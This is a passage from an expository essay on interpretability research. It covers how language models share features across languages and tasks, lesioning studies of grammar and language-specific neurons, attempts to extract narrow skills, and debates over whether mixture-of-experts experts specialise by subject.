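The model also shares concepts between languages. The team asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found features for "opposite" and for smallness that worked in all three. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English question, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. Replacing the smallness features with "hot" features also worked. Of the 27 features in the shared part of the circuit, 20 were active in all three languages, though only ten were influential enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more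 features between languages than a smaller model did, which suggests that bigger networks rely more on common parts, but this comparison covers only two models.

Other researchers have measured how much the circuits for different tasks overlap. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared two tasks in a medium-sized GPT-2: working out who received something in a sentence about two people, and naming the colour of an object in a list. The two circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads. The overlap makes sense because both tasks involve picking one item out of several in the text. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that 73% of the heads it linked to a task stayed the same when the prompt contained examples instead of instructions. It also found that unrelated tasks, such as translation and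 recalling facts, often used different heads.

How much sharing researchers find also depends on the size of the parts they compare. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the circuits for six tasks in a small Llama model had 17 components in common, and 14 of these were whole blocks of neurons. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to one task, so two tasks that share a block may use different neurons within it. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) notes that even a shared attention head can do different work in different tasks. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) advises against assuming that components are, or are not, reused in a new case.

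### Grammar and single languages

Language is a reasonable place to look for parts of a network that specialise by subject. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that models use many of the same units for different kinds of grammatical agreement. Removing the most important 0.5% of units lowered scores on BLiMP, the grammar test used in the BabyLM contest, by 5.3%, against 1.0% for units chosen at random. When the researchers removed 5% of units, the gap narrowed to 15.2% against 12.7%, because removing that many units harms a network whichever ones are chosen.

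Setting a neuron to zero can disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to that neuron's function, especially if its normal values are extreme. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) raises this general problem with such experiments in criticising an earlier claim that models contain a "language network" like the one in the brain. The earlier work also hadn't checked that the damage was confined to language.

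Language models also show some specialisation by language, but much of what they use is shared across languages. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) found in six models a large core that every language depended on, and smaller parts that mattered mostly for one language. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English in 17 models. Switching off the "Chinese" neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17, but switching off the "English" neurons reliably hurt English more in only five. The result also depended on how the neurons were chosen.

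### Whether a narrow skill can stand alone

If a model's programming skill came from separate parts, an engineer should be able to train those parts alone or extract them from a larger model. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tried both in *On the creation of narrow AI*.

The training experiment used strings of 64 zeros and ones. Each of four simple tasks was to say whether a particular set of four digits contained an odd or even number of ones. The hard task was to do this for all 16 of those digits together. None of the 40 networks trained on the hard task alone had learned it after two billion examples. Another 40 were trained on a mixture of all five tasks, and 27 of these learned the hard one, usually within 200 million examples, although it made up only a fifth of their training examples.

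The likely reason is that the hard task contains the simple ones. Broad training taught the network to tell odd from even for each set of four digits, so it only had to combine four results rather than learn a rule for all 16 digits from scratch.

The researchers call their task "fairly contrived" and note that self-driving cars don't need to read the internet first. Still, their result gives a new reason why breadth might help even a specialist. Nobody can be sure in advance which tasks are unrelated, and a specialist may never learn its target task if its training leaves out another task that leads to it.

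Researchers removed neurons from a Llama model with about a billion weights to make a smaller model for the programming language Python. After some further training on Python, the smaller model did better than one of the same size trained from scratch on the same amount of data, so the general model did contain something useful for programming. However, after further training, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least useful for Python. The researchers evidently hadn't found a distinct set of neurons that held the skill, though their method for choosing neurons was fairly simple and a better one might have done more.

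### What the "experts" are expert in

Designers build divisions into many large models. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each layer contains dozens of small networks called experts, and a router saves computation by sending each word, or piece of a word, to only a few of them. The designers don't assign the experts subjects such as law or chemistry, so any division of labour among them develops during training.

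Researchers disagreed throughout 2026 about whether the experts in mixture-of-experts models specialize by subject. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, sorted exam questions into nine subject areas and recorded which experts three models used. In the layers they list, the same two to five experts, which they call a "standing committee", received between 30% and 70% of the router's weight whatever the subject. When they disabled the committee in a single layer of one model, accuracy fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, but they didn't disable other experts for comparison. They also took their measurements mostly at the last word of each question. Multiple-choice questions tend to end alike, which would make expert use look more similar across subjects than it is.

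On the other side, *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026) found at least one expert specific to mathematics in each of ten models. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, think neither description fits. They had a language model describe hundreds of experts from the texts that affected each one most, and found that most performed narrow, specific tasks. One closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language used for mathematics, and another continues lists of Iranian provinces and districts.

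An expert may also have many largely unrelated functions. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert, then sorted the features for all experts into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 features should fall into one group if it had a single subject, and into about 17 if they were a random selection. The average was about 11. Lasy and colleagues suggest that giving one expert several unrelated functions is efficient because they are seldom needed at the same time and so rarely interfere with each other.

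The clearest evidence that experts specialize by subject comes from Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*. They argue that how often the router picks an expert is a poor measure of what that expert contributes, so they measured how much each expert contributed to each feature in the layer's output. In one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router gave its first choice among eight experts 23% of the weight on average, but the top contributor to a feature supplied 51% of that feature. Judged by contribution, the experts fell into 11 broad areas, with programming, mathematics and text formatting among the largest. Within programming, one expert dealt mainly with Java and another with web pages.

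Wang and colleagues had studied the same model and found that three experts in one late layer received half of the router's weight in every subject. Zhuo and colleagues found that each of the 128 experts in a late layer dominated some features. The two results are compatible if a few experts handle what every text requires, such as common words and the form of a question, and the rest add particular content. Wang and colleagues suggest something similar.

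Engineers have begun to use this partial separation. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026) describes a coding model made by deleting half of a larger model's experts. It also reviews work on translation in which deleting half the experts did almost no harm, and work in medicine in which factual reliability declined before the usual scores did. A specialist model made this way can therefore pass its tests despite having become less reliable. Since the coding model keeps half the experts, and most of those presumably do more than write code, the method is closer to shrinking the whole network than to extracting a separate coding module.

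### Many parts from one process

These findings cover only a small part of what happens in a network. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the questions they try, that they publish the successes, and that even those capture only a fraction of the mechanism. They trace a simplified copy of the model and then check the main steps in the original. Most of the other studies use open models much weaker than the best systems of late 2026. Nearly all of this research explains how a model chooses its next word or number, but a long proof takes many thousands of such choices.

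Within those limits, it looks unlikely that a single general mechanism does all the thinking. Researchers can change one feature and alter a sum without affecting the rest of the answer, and they can damage a model's Chinese more than its English. The networks also don't divide neatly into mechanisms for separate domains, because most parts are smaller than a domain and many work across several. The findings best fit a network of many parts, some much broader than others, all produced by one general learning process. Heyes proposes something similar for people, but in a language model we know the process was general because engineers wrote it.

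A trained network may also contain a general mechanism for learning, and this possibility may matter most for forecasting. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games without any change to its weights, so something inside the trained network must be able to learn. Researchers have known for years about a simple example, *induction heads*. These are attention heads that find an earlier passage matching the current text and predict that whatever followed it will follow again. They work on names, code and nonsense syllables, so they are general. But working out the rules of a game takes much more than copying a pattern, and the circuits researchers have traced so far don't show whether that ability comes from one mechanism or many small ones.
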